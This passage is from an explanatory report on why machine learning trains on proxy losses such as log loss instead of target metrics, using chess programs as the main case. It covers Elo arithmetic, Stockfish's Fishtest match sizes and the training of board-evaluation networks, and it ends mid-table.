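# Why machine learning trains on proxy error metrics instead of the real measure of success

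## What is a proxy error metric?

In machine learning, a proxy error metric is an error that developers reduce or monitor in place of the measure of success they care about, because it is easier to compute or optimise. A spam filter's developer wants it to misclassify few messages, but training usually lowers a different number, which depends on how much probability the filter gives to the right answer for each message. The two numbers tend to fall together, though they don't have to. In 2019, the blog Caches to Caches used the term "proxy metrics" for metrics optimised in place of the metric of interest, and described them as useful but in need of caution.

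### How a model learns from data

Most programs follow rules that a person wrote down, but for some tasks nobody knows how to write the rules. The *Introduction* to the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a device that must detect when someone says "Alexa". The microphone delivers about 44,000 samples a second, and no one can state a rule that turns those samples into a yes or a no. But people can recognize the word when they hear it, so they can collect recordings and attach the right answer (the label) to each. These labelled recordings are the training data.

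The developer then writes a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A neural network can have millions of them. With the parameters fixed at particular values, the program is a model. The first values are random and the first model is useless. To improve it, the developer needs a loss, a number that compares the model's outputs with the labels and is lower when they agree better. For each parameter, a computer can work out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone moved slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. One step of training subtracts a small fraction of the gradient, usually written η, from the parameters:

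new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The computer repeats this with one small batch of examples after another. A run typically takes several million steps, according to *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, a textbook by François Fleuret.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if tiny changes to the parameters change the loss. Many of the measures people care about don't respond to tiny changes, so if one of them is used as the loss, the gradient is zero and the parameters stay where they are.

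A low loss on the training data also doesn't prove that a model is good, because a large network can memorise its examples. Developers therefore hold back some data as a test set and measure performance on that. Dive into Deep Learning compares a network that memorises to a student who learns the practice questions by heart and does badly in the real exam. The gap between performance on training data and on new data is a separate problem from the gap between a proxy metric and the real measure of success. Unlimited training data would close the first gap but not necessarily the second.

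### Wish, target metric and surrogate loss

People usually start with a vague goal, such as a search engine that helps its users or a program that plays chess well. To check whether a system meets that goal, they pick a target metric, such as the share of answers that are right or the share of games won. They train the system on a surrogate loss, a proxy error metric with a useful gradient.

A target metric can fail to capture what people want. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) describes a "metric mismatch" that is common in industry, where a system improves on metrics computed offline, on stored data, but does no better online. Even a perfect training method would not help, because the developers were measuring the wrong thing. From here on, this report focuses mainly on the gap between the target metric and the surrogate loss, which arises even when everyone agrees on what to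 measure.

Textbooks present the use of a proxy as normal. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, states that "machine learning usually acts indirectly". Developers care about a performance measure P, which is defined on the test set and may be intractable, but they reduce a different quantity J in the hope of improving P. The chapter contrasts this with pure optimisation, where minimising J is itself the goal. Fleuret's book likewise describes the training loss as usually a proxy for the quantity people ultimately want to optimise.

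The usual reason for training on a proxy is that target metrics count distinct outcomes. An answer is right or wrong, and a search result is in third place or fourth. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026), an analysis of losses for classification and ranking, notes that such metrics are discrete, so gradient methods cannot optimise them directly. Many metrics therefore cannot serve as a loss, although any loss can serve as a metric, as Manning's *Loss functions and metrics*, a chapter of a practical handbook, observes.

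Developers can use a proxy error metric to select a model as well as to train it. During a long training run, they save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each pass through the training data, then keep the copy that scores best on held-back validation data. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this validation criterion from both the training loss and the target metric. If developers care about accuracy but choose the checkpoint by its log loss (defined below), log loss is a proxy in that choice too.

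### The chess case

In chess, the target metric closely matches the wish, since the aim is to win and wins are easy to count. Training is harder, because it is not obvious how a small change to one parameter would alter the program's chance of winning a whole game. Developers can instead train a model on the simpler task of predicting, from a single board, whether a given player went on to win the game. Finished games supply the labels. On its turn, the program can then prefer moves that lead to boards with a high estimated chance of coming from a game it would win. The proxy is the model's error on these predictions, and the target metric is the share of games the program wins.

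That share means little without the name of the opponent, since almost any program wins nine games in ten against a beginner. Chess players deal with this through the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score in one game is

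expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the expected score to 0.64, and a 200-point lead raises it to 0.76. At 400 points it is 10/11, or about 0.91, which is why Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* describes a 400-point lead as making a player ten times as likely to win as the opponent. Strictly, the formula gives the expected score, not the probability of winning. An expected score of 0.75 could describe a player who wins three games in four and loses the fourth, or one who wins half the games and draws the rest.

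The 400 was chosen for convenience. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, according to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), and Elo wanted a lead of that size to mean an expected score of about 75%. Using 400, twice the class width, gives 75.97%, which was close enough. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls the scale arbitrary in its rating rules and uses printed tables to convert between scores and rating differences. A rating has meaning only relative to the ratings of other players in the same pool.

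After an event, a player's rating changes by K × (points scored − points expected), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings react. With K = 32, a player rated 1613 who was expected to score 2.88 points in five games but scored 2.5 drops to 1601. The calculation uses no information about board positions or moves, so a rating can show that a program got stronger but not which of its parameters to change.

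### Five cases in which the proxy prefers the worse classifier

The board model is a classifier that assigns each board to one of two classes, won or lost. It gives each class a probability and picks the more probable one. There are two common ways to score it.

The 0-1 loss is 0 if a classifier chooses the right class and 1 if it chooses the wrong one. Its average over many cases is the error rate, the fraction of cases the classifier gets wrong.

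Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, depends on the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, not on which class it chose. If that probability is p, the loss is −ln(p), which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Suppose two classifiers each judge the same five boards.

| | Probability given to the right class | Errors | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0 of 5 | 0.67 |
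| Model B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 0.19 |

Model A classifies every board correctly by a very narrow margin and has a log loss of 0.67 on each. Model B has a log loss of 0.01 on each of four boards and 0.92 on the fifth, where it gave the wrong class a probability of 0.60, so its average is 0.19. Model B therefore has the better proxy score despite making more errors, and a developer who chose between the two by log loss would accept an error rate of 20% instead of 0%.

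The order is also easy to flip. If Model B had given the fifth board 0.01 instead of 0.40, its error rate would still be 20%, but that one very confident mistake would raise its mean log loss to 0.93 and put Model A ahead. Something like this happens in real training runs. Earlier work that Apicella and colleagues discuss found that validation loss rose while accuracy on the same data held steady or improved, because a small group of examples had extremely large losses.

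Log loss is still useful for training because it reflects small improvements. If the probability in Model B's weak answer rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the log loss on that board falls from 0.92 to 0.89, but the 0-1 loss stays at 1 until the probability passes 0.50. Only log loss therefore has a nonzero gradient to train on. A log loss of zero also means a 0-1 loss of zero, since the model must give the right class a probability of 1 in every case. Statistical theory addresses what can be guaranteed when the log loss is above zero.

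Model B might still have a lower error rate than Model A on new boards, because Model A's answers are so close to 0.50 that a slight difference in a board could make them wrong. Training on 0-1 loss could not improve Model A further, since it has no errors left to remove, whereas log loss would keep pushing its 0.51s upwards. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* reports that this continued training often helps, and that with log loss as the surrogate, the error rate on the test set can keep falling long after the error rate on the training set has reached zero. Five boards are too few to show whether Model A or Model B would benefit, but they do show that log loss and error rate can rank models differently.

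Apicella and colleagues measured how much a developer loses by relying on the proxy to choose a checkpoint. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image collections, using log loss and two alternative training losses. For each run, they compared the checkpoint selected by a given criterion with the run's best checkpoint, judging both on test data by accuracy or one of two related scores. As one would expect, when every checkpoint was available, selecting by the target metric itself often did as well as selecting by a loss, or better.

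The result changed when the same criterion also decided when to stop, ending the run after 20 passes through the data without an improvement. Selecting by the target metric could then leave a larger gap than selecting by a loss. This is likely because accuracy changes in jumps, so it can stay flat for 20 passes while log loss is still falling, and training then stops too early. The finding goes against what the 2016 textbook describes as the typical practice, which is to stop based on the true measure, such as the 0-1 loss on validation data. No criterion was best in every setting, and using the same loss for validation as for training helped only in some.

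The two kinds of measure differ in survival prediction as well as in classification. A survival model estimates how long patients will live, and the usual metric depends only on whether it puts the patients in the right order, while the usual losses score the probabilities it predicts. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) measures this mismatch by the rank correlation between the loss and the metric during training, and by how much performance drops when someone selects a model by its loss.

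### Whether log loss is a stand-in at all

Some teachers of the subject think log loss can be justified without the error rate. The University of Cambridge's *Deep learning* lecture notes recommend treating a neural network as a probability model, whose job is to give high probability to what actually happened. Minimising log loss is the same as maximising that probability over the whole dataset, so on this view log loss is the real measure and Model B deserved its better score. The notes mock the standard story, in which developers want few mistakes, find that they cannot differentiate a count of mistakes, then choose another loss arbitrarily and hope it works.

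Which model is better seems to depend on how someone will use the output. Someone who needs only a yes or no has reason to prefer Model A on those five boards, but someone betting at the stated odds would much rather have Model B, because Model A's 0.51s are barely better than a coin toss.

A chess program has to choose among moves, so it needs to know which of several boards is the most promising. A classifier that labels them all "won" doesn't help it choose. The classifier's error rate is therefore also a proxy, since a program could classify more boards correctly, or lower its log loss, without winning more games.

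## Why can a chess program not be trained directly on its chance of winning?

Training a chess program directly on its chance of winning is impractical because nobody can compute that chance exactly, and estimates of it are too rough and take too much computation to guide millions of small training steps. In principle, the win rate could still serve as a training objective. The program's parameters determine its moves, and its moves affect its results, so its win rate is a function of its parameters, just as a loss is.

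To write the function down, call the parameters θ. Then choose a set of opponents, decide how many games to play against each, and fix the openings and the thinking time. Call this whole arrangement Q. The program's expected score is

J(θ) = sum over all possible games g of P(g | θ, Q) × r(g)

Here r(g) is the result of game g (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss), and P(g | θ, Q) is the probability of that exact game. If there are no draws, J is the chance of winning. For a given opponent and opening, P is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in the game. A typical game lasts about 80 plies (a ply is one move by one player), so about 40 of those probabilities come from the program and depend on θ, and the other 40 come from the opponent.

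To train on J, a developer would need the gradient of this sum.

### Too many games to add up

Calculating the exact chance of winning requires a sum over every possible line of play, and there are far too many to add up. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, gives figures for chess of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, counting each player's moves separately. Multiplying 35 by itself 80 times gives about 3 × 10^123 lines of play. A computer that checked a billion lines a second would need about 10^107 years to check them all.

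An exception is a match between two programs that never make random choices. They play the same game every time from the same opening, so one game gives the exact result for that opening. But developers want a program that is strong from many openings and against opponents who vary their play, so a vast number of move sequences could occur.

When people call a board "won", they sometimes mean that it is won under perfect play. Silver and colleagues distinguish a board's value under perfect play, written v*, from its value for a particular player p, written v^p. Under perfect play every board is a win, a draw or a loss, with no probability involved. A computer can work out which by going backwards from the end of the game. A board is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a board that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every move leads to a board that is won for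 the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. The value v^p is the average result if player p plays both sides from that board onward, mistakes included.

A position's value under perfect play, v*, can differ a lot from its result in a real game. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, discusses a nine-piece position from a 2023 game between Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson. White was winning under perfect play, but the game ended in a draw. Knowing v* for every board would let a program hold every drawn position and win every won one. It still wouldn't maximise J, because v* is the same for a drawn position that opponents often misplay as for one that they find easy, so the program would have no reason to prefer the first.

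The size of chess doesn't rule out a shortcut to v*. With 10^123 lines, listing every game is impossible, but some method might find v* without the list. Nim has such a method, even though Fraenkel, a mathematician who has studied the complexity of games, points out that a moderate game of nim has more possible moves than chess. In nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and simple arithmetic on the heap sizes gives a winning move whenever one exists.

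The best-known evidence against a shortcut to perfect play comes from a generalised version of chess, played on an n by n board with more pieces as n grows. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*, proved that the time needed to find perfect play in the hardest positions grows exponentially with n. Their proof leaves out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The result also does not cover the ordinary 8 by 8 board, which has a finite number of positions, so a big enough table could hold all the answers. It makes a general shortcut look unlikely, but nobody has shown that ordinary chess lacks one.

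People have built such tables for the end of the game, when few of the original 32 pieces remain, by working backwards from checkmates. Complete tables exist for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 positions with exactly seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. Lichess now offers a partial eight-piece table that takes up 63 tebibytes. It covers 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, but these make up about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* estimates that the complete set will exceed 700 terabytes, and Lichess describes it as not on the horizon.

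Away from the endgame, programs search a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting positions are. Stockfish, which has been among the strongest chess programs for years, can examine millions of positions a second. Even so, the Stockfish project's FAQ says that a search of every legal move would reach a depth of only about 8 to 10 plies (turns by one player). Stockfish searches much deeper by discarding more than 90% of the moves, and as a result it sometimes misses a short forced mate.

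### A win rate with no slope

Developers can estimate a chess program's win rate by counting the points from a sample of a few thousand games. But to train on it they also need a gradient, and the win rate of an ordinary chess program has no useful gradient.

An ordinary program plays whichever move has the highest score. Suppose it is choosing between two moves, and it scores the first at 0.62 and the second at 0.58 + 0.1w, where w is one of its parameters. It plays the first move if w is below 0.4 and the second if w is above 0.4. Suppose also that, against these opponents, it wins 55% of games after playing the first move and 61% after playing the second.

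If w is now 0.10, raising it to 0.11 changes the second score from 0.590 to 0.591. The program still plays the first move, so its win rate stays at 55% and the gradient is zero. The win rate doesn't change until w reaches 0.4, where it jumps to 61%. Gradient descent would never reach 0.4, because a zero gradient leaves w where it is. The win rate is flat between jumps, just as the 0-1 loss is.

The program makes dozens of such choices in a full game and thousands across many openings, so its overall win rate has many small jumps instead of one large one. A big change to w might cross enough of these jumps to show a trend, but the gradient is still zero at almost every setting of the parameters. Searching ahead doesn't help, because a search is a long series of comparisons between scores, and tiny changes to the parameters leave nearly all the results of those comparisons the same.

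If a program picks its moves at random, with better-scored moves more likely, its win rate does change smoothly with its parameters. Policy gradient methods use this, but they still have to estimate the slope from game results, which are very noisy.

### How many games it takes to see a small gain

Suppose there are no draws and two programs are equally strong. Each game is then like a coin toss, with a result of 0 or 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over N games has a standard error of 0.5/√N, which is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which here is 1/√N. To detect a gap of size g, the number of games must be about

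N = 1/g²

For 51% against 50%, g is 0.01 and N is 10,000. Under the Elo formula, which relates playing strength to expected score, one extra Elo point between equal players adds only about 0.00144 to the expected score.

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Games needed without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | about 100 |
| 51% | 7 | 10,000 |
| 50.14% | 1 | about 480,000 |
| 50.014% | 0.1 | about 48 million |

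Detecting a gain one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many games. Even in a match of 480,000 games, a program that really is 1 point stronger will lead by at least two standard errors only about half the time.

Suppose a developer estimates the gradient for a network with a million parameters by changing one parameter slightly at a time and measuring the win rate. If each change shifted the win rate by a full percentage point, each test would take 10,000 games, so a single training step would take ten billion. At ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, an 80-ply game lasts up to 28 seconds. Ten thousand processor cores, each playing one game at a time, could need most of a year to finish that step, and a training run can take several million steps. Most changes would shift the win rate by much less than a percentage point, so the tests would need even more games.

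The developer could instead nudge all million parameters at once, in random directions, and play a match between the two versions. This needs far fewer games per step, but the result reflects the combined effect of every nudge, so it gives almost no information about any one of them.

Draws make results less variable, because a draw is worth the average of a win and a loss. If half of the games between equal programs are drawn, the variance halves, and so does the number of games needed to detect a given gap in expected score. But draws also shrink the gap between two programs, because the better one gains nothing from games that end in a draw anyway.

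The Stockfish FAQ describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing win. It meets the two-standard-error rule, because the winner's 58.5% score is about four standard errors above 50%. The same score over 100 games without draws would be less than two standard errors above 50%. Even so, the Elo gap is only about 60 points. Counting only the 21 decisive games would suggest a gap of about 390.

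The strongest chess programs now draw nearly all their games against each other when they start from balanced openings, so these matches provide little information about which program is better. Developers therefore test from openings that already give one side a clear advantage.

### What Stockfish's developers pay for one change

Stockfish's developers accept or reject most changes to the program based on matches played on Fishtest, a public system that spreads the games over many people's computers. Fishtest had a capacity of tens of thousands of processor cores in 2023, according to the release notes for Stockfish 16. The changed program usually plays the current one first in short games, with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, as described in the contributor guide *Creating my first test*. If it passes, it plays again with six times as much time.

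Fishtest decides when to stop a test based on the results so far. In the usual test with short games, it compares the hypothesis that the change is worth nothing with the hypothesis that it is worth 2 points on an adjusted Elo scale. The change passes once the results are about 19 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and fails once they are about 19 times as likely under the first. Tests of clearly good or clearly bad changes therefore finish early. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the adjustment to the Elo scale keeps the expected length of a test from depending on how many games are drawn.

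A change to the program's search from February 2026 shows how many games it takes to test a small improvement. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records that the new version won 23,291 short games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286. Its lead of 396 wins over 89,472 games is worth about 1.5 Elo points. The second stage of testing took another 95,880 games.

Fishtest also reduces the number of games it needs by scoring them in pairs. The two programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours between games. If an opening strongly favours White, each program tends to win once, and the advantage cancels out. In the February test with short games, 48% of games were drawn. Draws at that rate reduce the number of games needed to detect one Elo point at two standard errors from about 480,000 to about 250,000. Based on the results of that test, scoring by pairs reduces it further,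 to about 130,000.

The totals vary widely between changes. One change from December 2025 passed its first stage after only 14,992 games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359*, 2025). Another needed 434,784 short games and finished with just 889 more wins than losses (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638*, 2026). A simplification of one formula took 517,472 short games and passed with slightly more losses than wins, because a simplification only has to avoid making the program noticeably weaker (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422*, 2026). Another test failed after 376,800 games (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, 2026).

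All those games produce a single yes or no about one change that a person has already written. The developers do sometimes use match results to adjust a few of the program's constants. They raise the constants in one copy, lower them in another, play two games, and move each constant according to wins minus losses. According to the contributor guide, the copies must differ enough to measurably affect the results, and tuning many values at once tends to produce random change.

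Stockfish's developers use a proxy to train the neural network that evaluates board positions. The first network, added in August 2020, learned from existing evaluations of millions of positions, according to Stockfish's announcement. The developers then played 60,000 games and measured a gain of 93 Elo points, give or take 2. Even without draws, about 60 games would have been enough to detect an improvement that large. Matches are a good way to judge a finished network, but one training step changes a network far too little for a match of any reasonable length to detect.

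### One result for forty moves

A chess program makes about 40 moves in a game but gets only one result, which applies equally to all of them. If the program wins, some of those moves probably helped, many made no difference, and a few may have been mistakes that the opponent failed to punish.

The result of a game can mislead a program about which moves were good. In an ending that Lichess discusses, from a 2001 game between Viktor Korchnoi and Ruslan Ponomariov, White had a winning position and did win, but only after several errors by both players. A program that learned from the result alone would treat White's errors as good moves and Black's best replies as bad ones.

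Given enough games, these mistakes average out. Good moves appear in wins a little more often than bad ones do, so a program will improve on average if it makes every move from a won game more likely and every move from a lost game less likely. Silver and colleagues trained one of AlphaGo's networks this way. But the effect of any single move is hard to separate from the effects of all the others. If two moves from the same position lead to wins 51% and 50% of the time, telling them apart by the two-standard-error rule takes about 20,000 games with each, all starting from that position, and in normal play most positions from the middle of a game never come up again.

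Endgame tables remove this problem where they exist. If the table gives a win before a move and a draw after it, the move was a mistake, and no further games are needed to show that. Without a table, even experts can take decades to find out which move mattered. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, one position had only one drawing move. It took about thirty years to establish that convincingly, and the partial eight-piece table now confirms it.

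### Whose games count

Everything so far has assumed a fixed set of opponents, but J can vary a great deal with the opponent, even among strong programs. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo play three other Go programs, each of which started with four free moves. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi, and none of these rates is its true chance of winning.

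The choice of opponents, and how often the program plays each, also affects which changes count as improvements. Suppose a new setting raises a program's score against opponent X from 60% to 64% but lowers its score against opponent Y from 50% to 48%. If half of the games are against each, the average score rises by 1 percentage point. If four games in five are against Y, it falls by 0.8 percentage points.

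A chess program's measured lead over the same opponent also depends on the openings and thinking time. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the project's measurements, compares version 17 with version 14. With less thinking time, version 17 led by 165 Elo points with one set of openings and by 108 with another. With more thinking time, it led by 164 and 72, respectively.

A developer can make the chance of winning a definite measure by fixing the opponents and conditions, as Fishtest does when it plays each changed version against the current program. But a program could improve against its own previous version without improving as much against others. The risk is greater when a program learns by playing itself, because it may learn to exploit patterns in its own current play. Silver and colleagues guarded against this by choosing AlphaGo's training opponents at random from its earlier versions.

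Developers cannot in practice compute a program's exact chance of winning, because the sum covers some 10^123 lines of play. They can estimate it by playing matches, but the matches take far too much computation to repeat for every parameter at every step of training.

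## How does classifying boards as won or lost stand in for winning?

Training a network on finished games to estimate the chance of winning from a board avoids having to play matches at every training step. The network serves as the program's evaluation function, a function that gives a board a score or an estimated chance of winning.

The idea predates modern neural networks. Buro's *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* compared three statistical methods for building an evaluation function from classified boards of the board game Othello, and judged them by tournament results. Logistic regression, which amounts to a one-layer network trained on log loss, gave the best results. Buro credits Lee and Mahajan with a 1988 version that used boards classified as wins or losses to predict the chance of winning.

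### From finished games to a move

In *DeepChess*, David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2017) built a chess program this way. They started with 640,000 games from CCRL, a public collection of games between chess programs. White won 221,695 of them and Black won 164,387. They discarded the draws, which did not help in their experiments, and took ten random boards from each remaining game, skipping the first five moves. They also skipped boards where the next move was a capture, because the other side usually recaptures at once, which erases the lead in material. This left about 3.9 million boards.

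Each board gets the label 1 if White won the game it came from and 0 if Black won. Nobody judges the board itself, so an even board from move 10 and a decisive one from move 40 of the same game get the same label.

Developers who keep drawn games commonly label them in one of two ways. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, counted a draw as half a win, so its network estimated an expected score instead of a chance of winning. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019, according to the project's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). Its networks can therefore distinguish a certain draw from a position that either side might win, even when both have an expected score of 0.5.

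The network receives each board as a list of numbers. DeepChess used 773 ones and zeros. Of these, 768 record which of the 12 kinds of piece stands on which of the 64 squares, and five record whose turn it is and who may still castle. A board classifier turns this list into a single score s, and a fixed formula converts the score to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 0.405 gives 0.6. The Elo formula has the same shape, with one unit of score equal to about 174 Elo points.

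In a variant by David and colleagues, the network looked at two boards, one from a game White won and one from a game Black won, and learned to tell which was which. A program only has to compare boards to choose a move, and pairing the boards gave about 6.5 trillion possible training examples.

To choose a move without search, a program tries each legal move, scores the resulting board and plays the move with the best score. If move A leads to a board scored 0.62 and move B to one scored 0.58, it plays A. But suppose the opponent's best reply to A leads to a board scored 0.30, and the best reply to B leads to one scored 0.55. A program that also considers replies would then play B. The same network can score the boards in both cases.

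Most chess programs search with the alpha-beta method, which abandons a line of play once it finds that the opponent would avoid it. With 35 legal moves per position, an eight-ply search would otherwise end in about 2 trillion boards, and alpha-beta can reduce that to about 1.5 million in the best case. David and colleagues put their network into the search of an existing program, Falcon, to replace an evaluation function that its developers had tuned by hand for nearly ten years. The new program beat another well-known program, Crafty, by 59 to 41 over 100 games. It scored 51.5 to 48.5 against the original Falcon, a margin too small to show which of the two is stronger.

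### The loss on one board

Suppose the network gives a board a 0.6 chance of coming from a won game. If the game was won, the log loss is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. If the game was lost, the network gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.4, so the loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the score s is very simple:

gradient = forecast − label

With a forecast of 0.6, the gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for a won game and 0.6 − 0 = +0.6 for a lost game. Training subtracts a fraction of the gradient, so a win raises the score and a loss lowers it. The score changes more when the forecast was further from the result.

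Suppose the data contain many boards that look the same to the network, and 7 in 10 of them come from won games. The network has to give them all the same forecast.

| Forecast | Loss if won | Loss if lost | Average loss | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.63 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.64 | +0.1 |
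| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 | +0.2 |

At 0.6, the seven won boards push the score up by more than the three lost boards push it down, so the forecast rises. At 0.7, the pushes cancel and the average loss is at its lowest. Although every label is 0 or 1, the network ends up with a probability that matches how often such boards were won. Even a good network is left with a loss of 0.61, because no single forecast can do better on boards that are sometimes won and sometimes lost.

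### Why no new matches are needed

For a set of N boards, the training objective is

L(θ) = (1/N) × sum over all boards of loss(forecast from θ, result)

During training, the parameters θ affect only the forecasts. The boards and results stay the same, so training can reuse the same games for millions of steps. In the expected score J, by contrast, θ also affects the games themselves.

Log loss is also smooth. A slightly better forecast lowers it even if the program would still choose the same moves, so training can continue when the win rate stays the same.

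Every board also contributes to the gradient for all the parameters. The computer works backwards through the network once to find how the loss would respond to each parameter, so it doesn't need to play a separate match for each one. A training step can use a modest number of boards. *Basic training procedure (train.py)* (Sobczyk, 2022), a guide to the software that trains Stockfish's networks, recommends 16,384.

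The result of one game is a noisy measure of how good a board is, just as it is of how good a move is. But the network uses the same parameters for every board, so what it learns from one position carries over to similar ones. It can therefore estimate the chance of winning from a position that has never occurred.

Silver and colleagues, who developed AlphaGo, could estimate the chance of winning from a board by having one network play the game out many times or by using a second network, the value network, to forecast the outcome. They found that a single forecast was nearly as accurate as playing the game out with their strongest move-choosing network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

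### Whose chance of winning it is

The forecast estimates how often the players in the data won from boards like this one. A different player might do better or worse from the same board.

There is still good reason to expect that choosing moves by these forecasts will help. Suppose the players in the data chose move A half the time and won 60% of those games, and chose move B the other half and won 50%, for an overall win rate of 55%. A program that always plays A, and then continues as they did, wins 60%. If it also picks the best-scored move on every later turn, its chance of winning stays the same or rises. The argument assumes exact forecasts and opponents who play like those in the data, neither of which a real program has.

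Even a classifier that exactly predicts how often the players in its data won can lead a stronger program to the wrong move. Suppose the program can choose between a complicated attacking position and a simple endgame. It would win from the attacking position 95% of the time, but the players in the data won from it only 60% of the time because they often made mistakes. Both would win the endgame 75% of the time. The classifier scores the attack at 0.60 and the endgame at 0.75, so the program chooses the endgame and lowers its chance of winning from 95% to 75%.

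When a player blunders and loses from a good position, all the earlier boards in that game get the label "lost". Over many games, these labels lower the classifier's forecast to match how often those players blundered. Blunders are more common in difficult positions, so the classifier undervalues positions that a more careful player could win. If blunders were equally common in all positions, the classifier would rank the boards in nearly the same order as it would without them.

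Training on games between better players should therefore produce more useful forecasts. AlphaGo, for example, played better with a value network trained on games by its strongest move-choosing network than with one trained on games by an earlier network that imitated human experts.

Stockfish's scores also depend on who is playing. According to lynx-chess' *WDL model*, a tool for fitting winning chances to games, a displayed score of 100 centipawns, nominally a one-pawn advantage, means that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning from that position at move 32 when it plays itself under set conditions. The developers have to update the conversion from internal scores to centipawns as the program changes. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, refitted it to 2 million recent games, which lowered the internal score that counts as 100 centipawns from 385 to 304.

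The choice of players also determines which boards the network sees. In *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, Thrun describes how this misled NeuroChess, a program from 1994 that learned partly from grandmaster games. Grandmasters usually move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so in their games a central queen is associated with winning. NeuroChess learned that a central queen is good in itself. In one published game, it moved its queen to the centre within the first three moves and soon had to rescue it from an attack. The problem disappeared when the program learned more from its own games, which included unsafe central queens, but this made training much slower.

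### When many boards share one result

Taking every board from a game gives more training examples, but when AlphaGo's developers tried it in their 2016 work, the value network memorised the games.

The network first learned from complete games between people. Its training minimised squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. Like log loss, squared error is lowest on average when the forecast matches the average result. The error fell to 0.19 on the training games but only to 0.37 on the test games. Neighbouring boards in a game of Go differ by a single stone and have the same label, so the network could memorise the results of particular games.

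The developers then generated a new dataset of 30 million boards, each from a separate game that AlphaGo played against itself. The error was 0.226 on the training boards and 0.234 on the test boards, so the gap between them fell from 0.18 to 0.008. The collection of human games contained about as many boards, 29.4 million, but they came from only 160,000 games, so roughly 184 boards shared each result.

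The two test errors are not directly comparable, because one comes from human games and the other from self-play. The much smaller gap between training and test error is better evidence that the memorising had stopped.

In each new game, the network that imitated people played up to a randomly chosen point. The computer then played one random legal move, and the strongest network finished the game for both sides. Only the board just after the random move went into the dataset. The value network therefore trained on some boards that good players would rarely reach, while the result still reflected strong play after the random move.

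DeepChess may have had a milder form of the same problem. David and colleagues reported that their network chose correctly in 98.0% of held-out pairs, and argued that it could not have overfitted because nearly every training pair was new. But the billion training pairs were made from only about 3.7 million boards, so each board appeared roughly 550 times. They also held out individual boards, not whole games, so nearly every held-out board came from a game that had supplied other boards for training. Some of the 98% could therefore reflect memorization. The match results are stronger evidence that the network had learned to judge positions.

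### Labels other than the result

A game's result is the most direct label, but it is the same for every board in the game. Developers have tried labels that can change from move to move.

NeuroChess used temporal-difference learning, which labels the final board of a game with the actual result and each earlier board with the network's own estimate for a later board. Thrun scored wins as 1, draws as 0 and losses as −1, and set the label for each earlier board to 0.98 times the network's estimate two plies later.

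A strong chess program could also score each board. Suppose White has a good position, blunders after the third of four boards and loses shortly after the fourth. The numbers below are White's chances of winning, without NeuroChess's factor of 0.98.

| | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Board 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's current forecast | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Label from the result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
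| Temporal-difference label | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Label from a strong program | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
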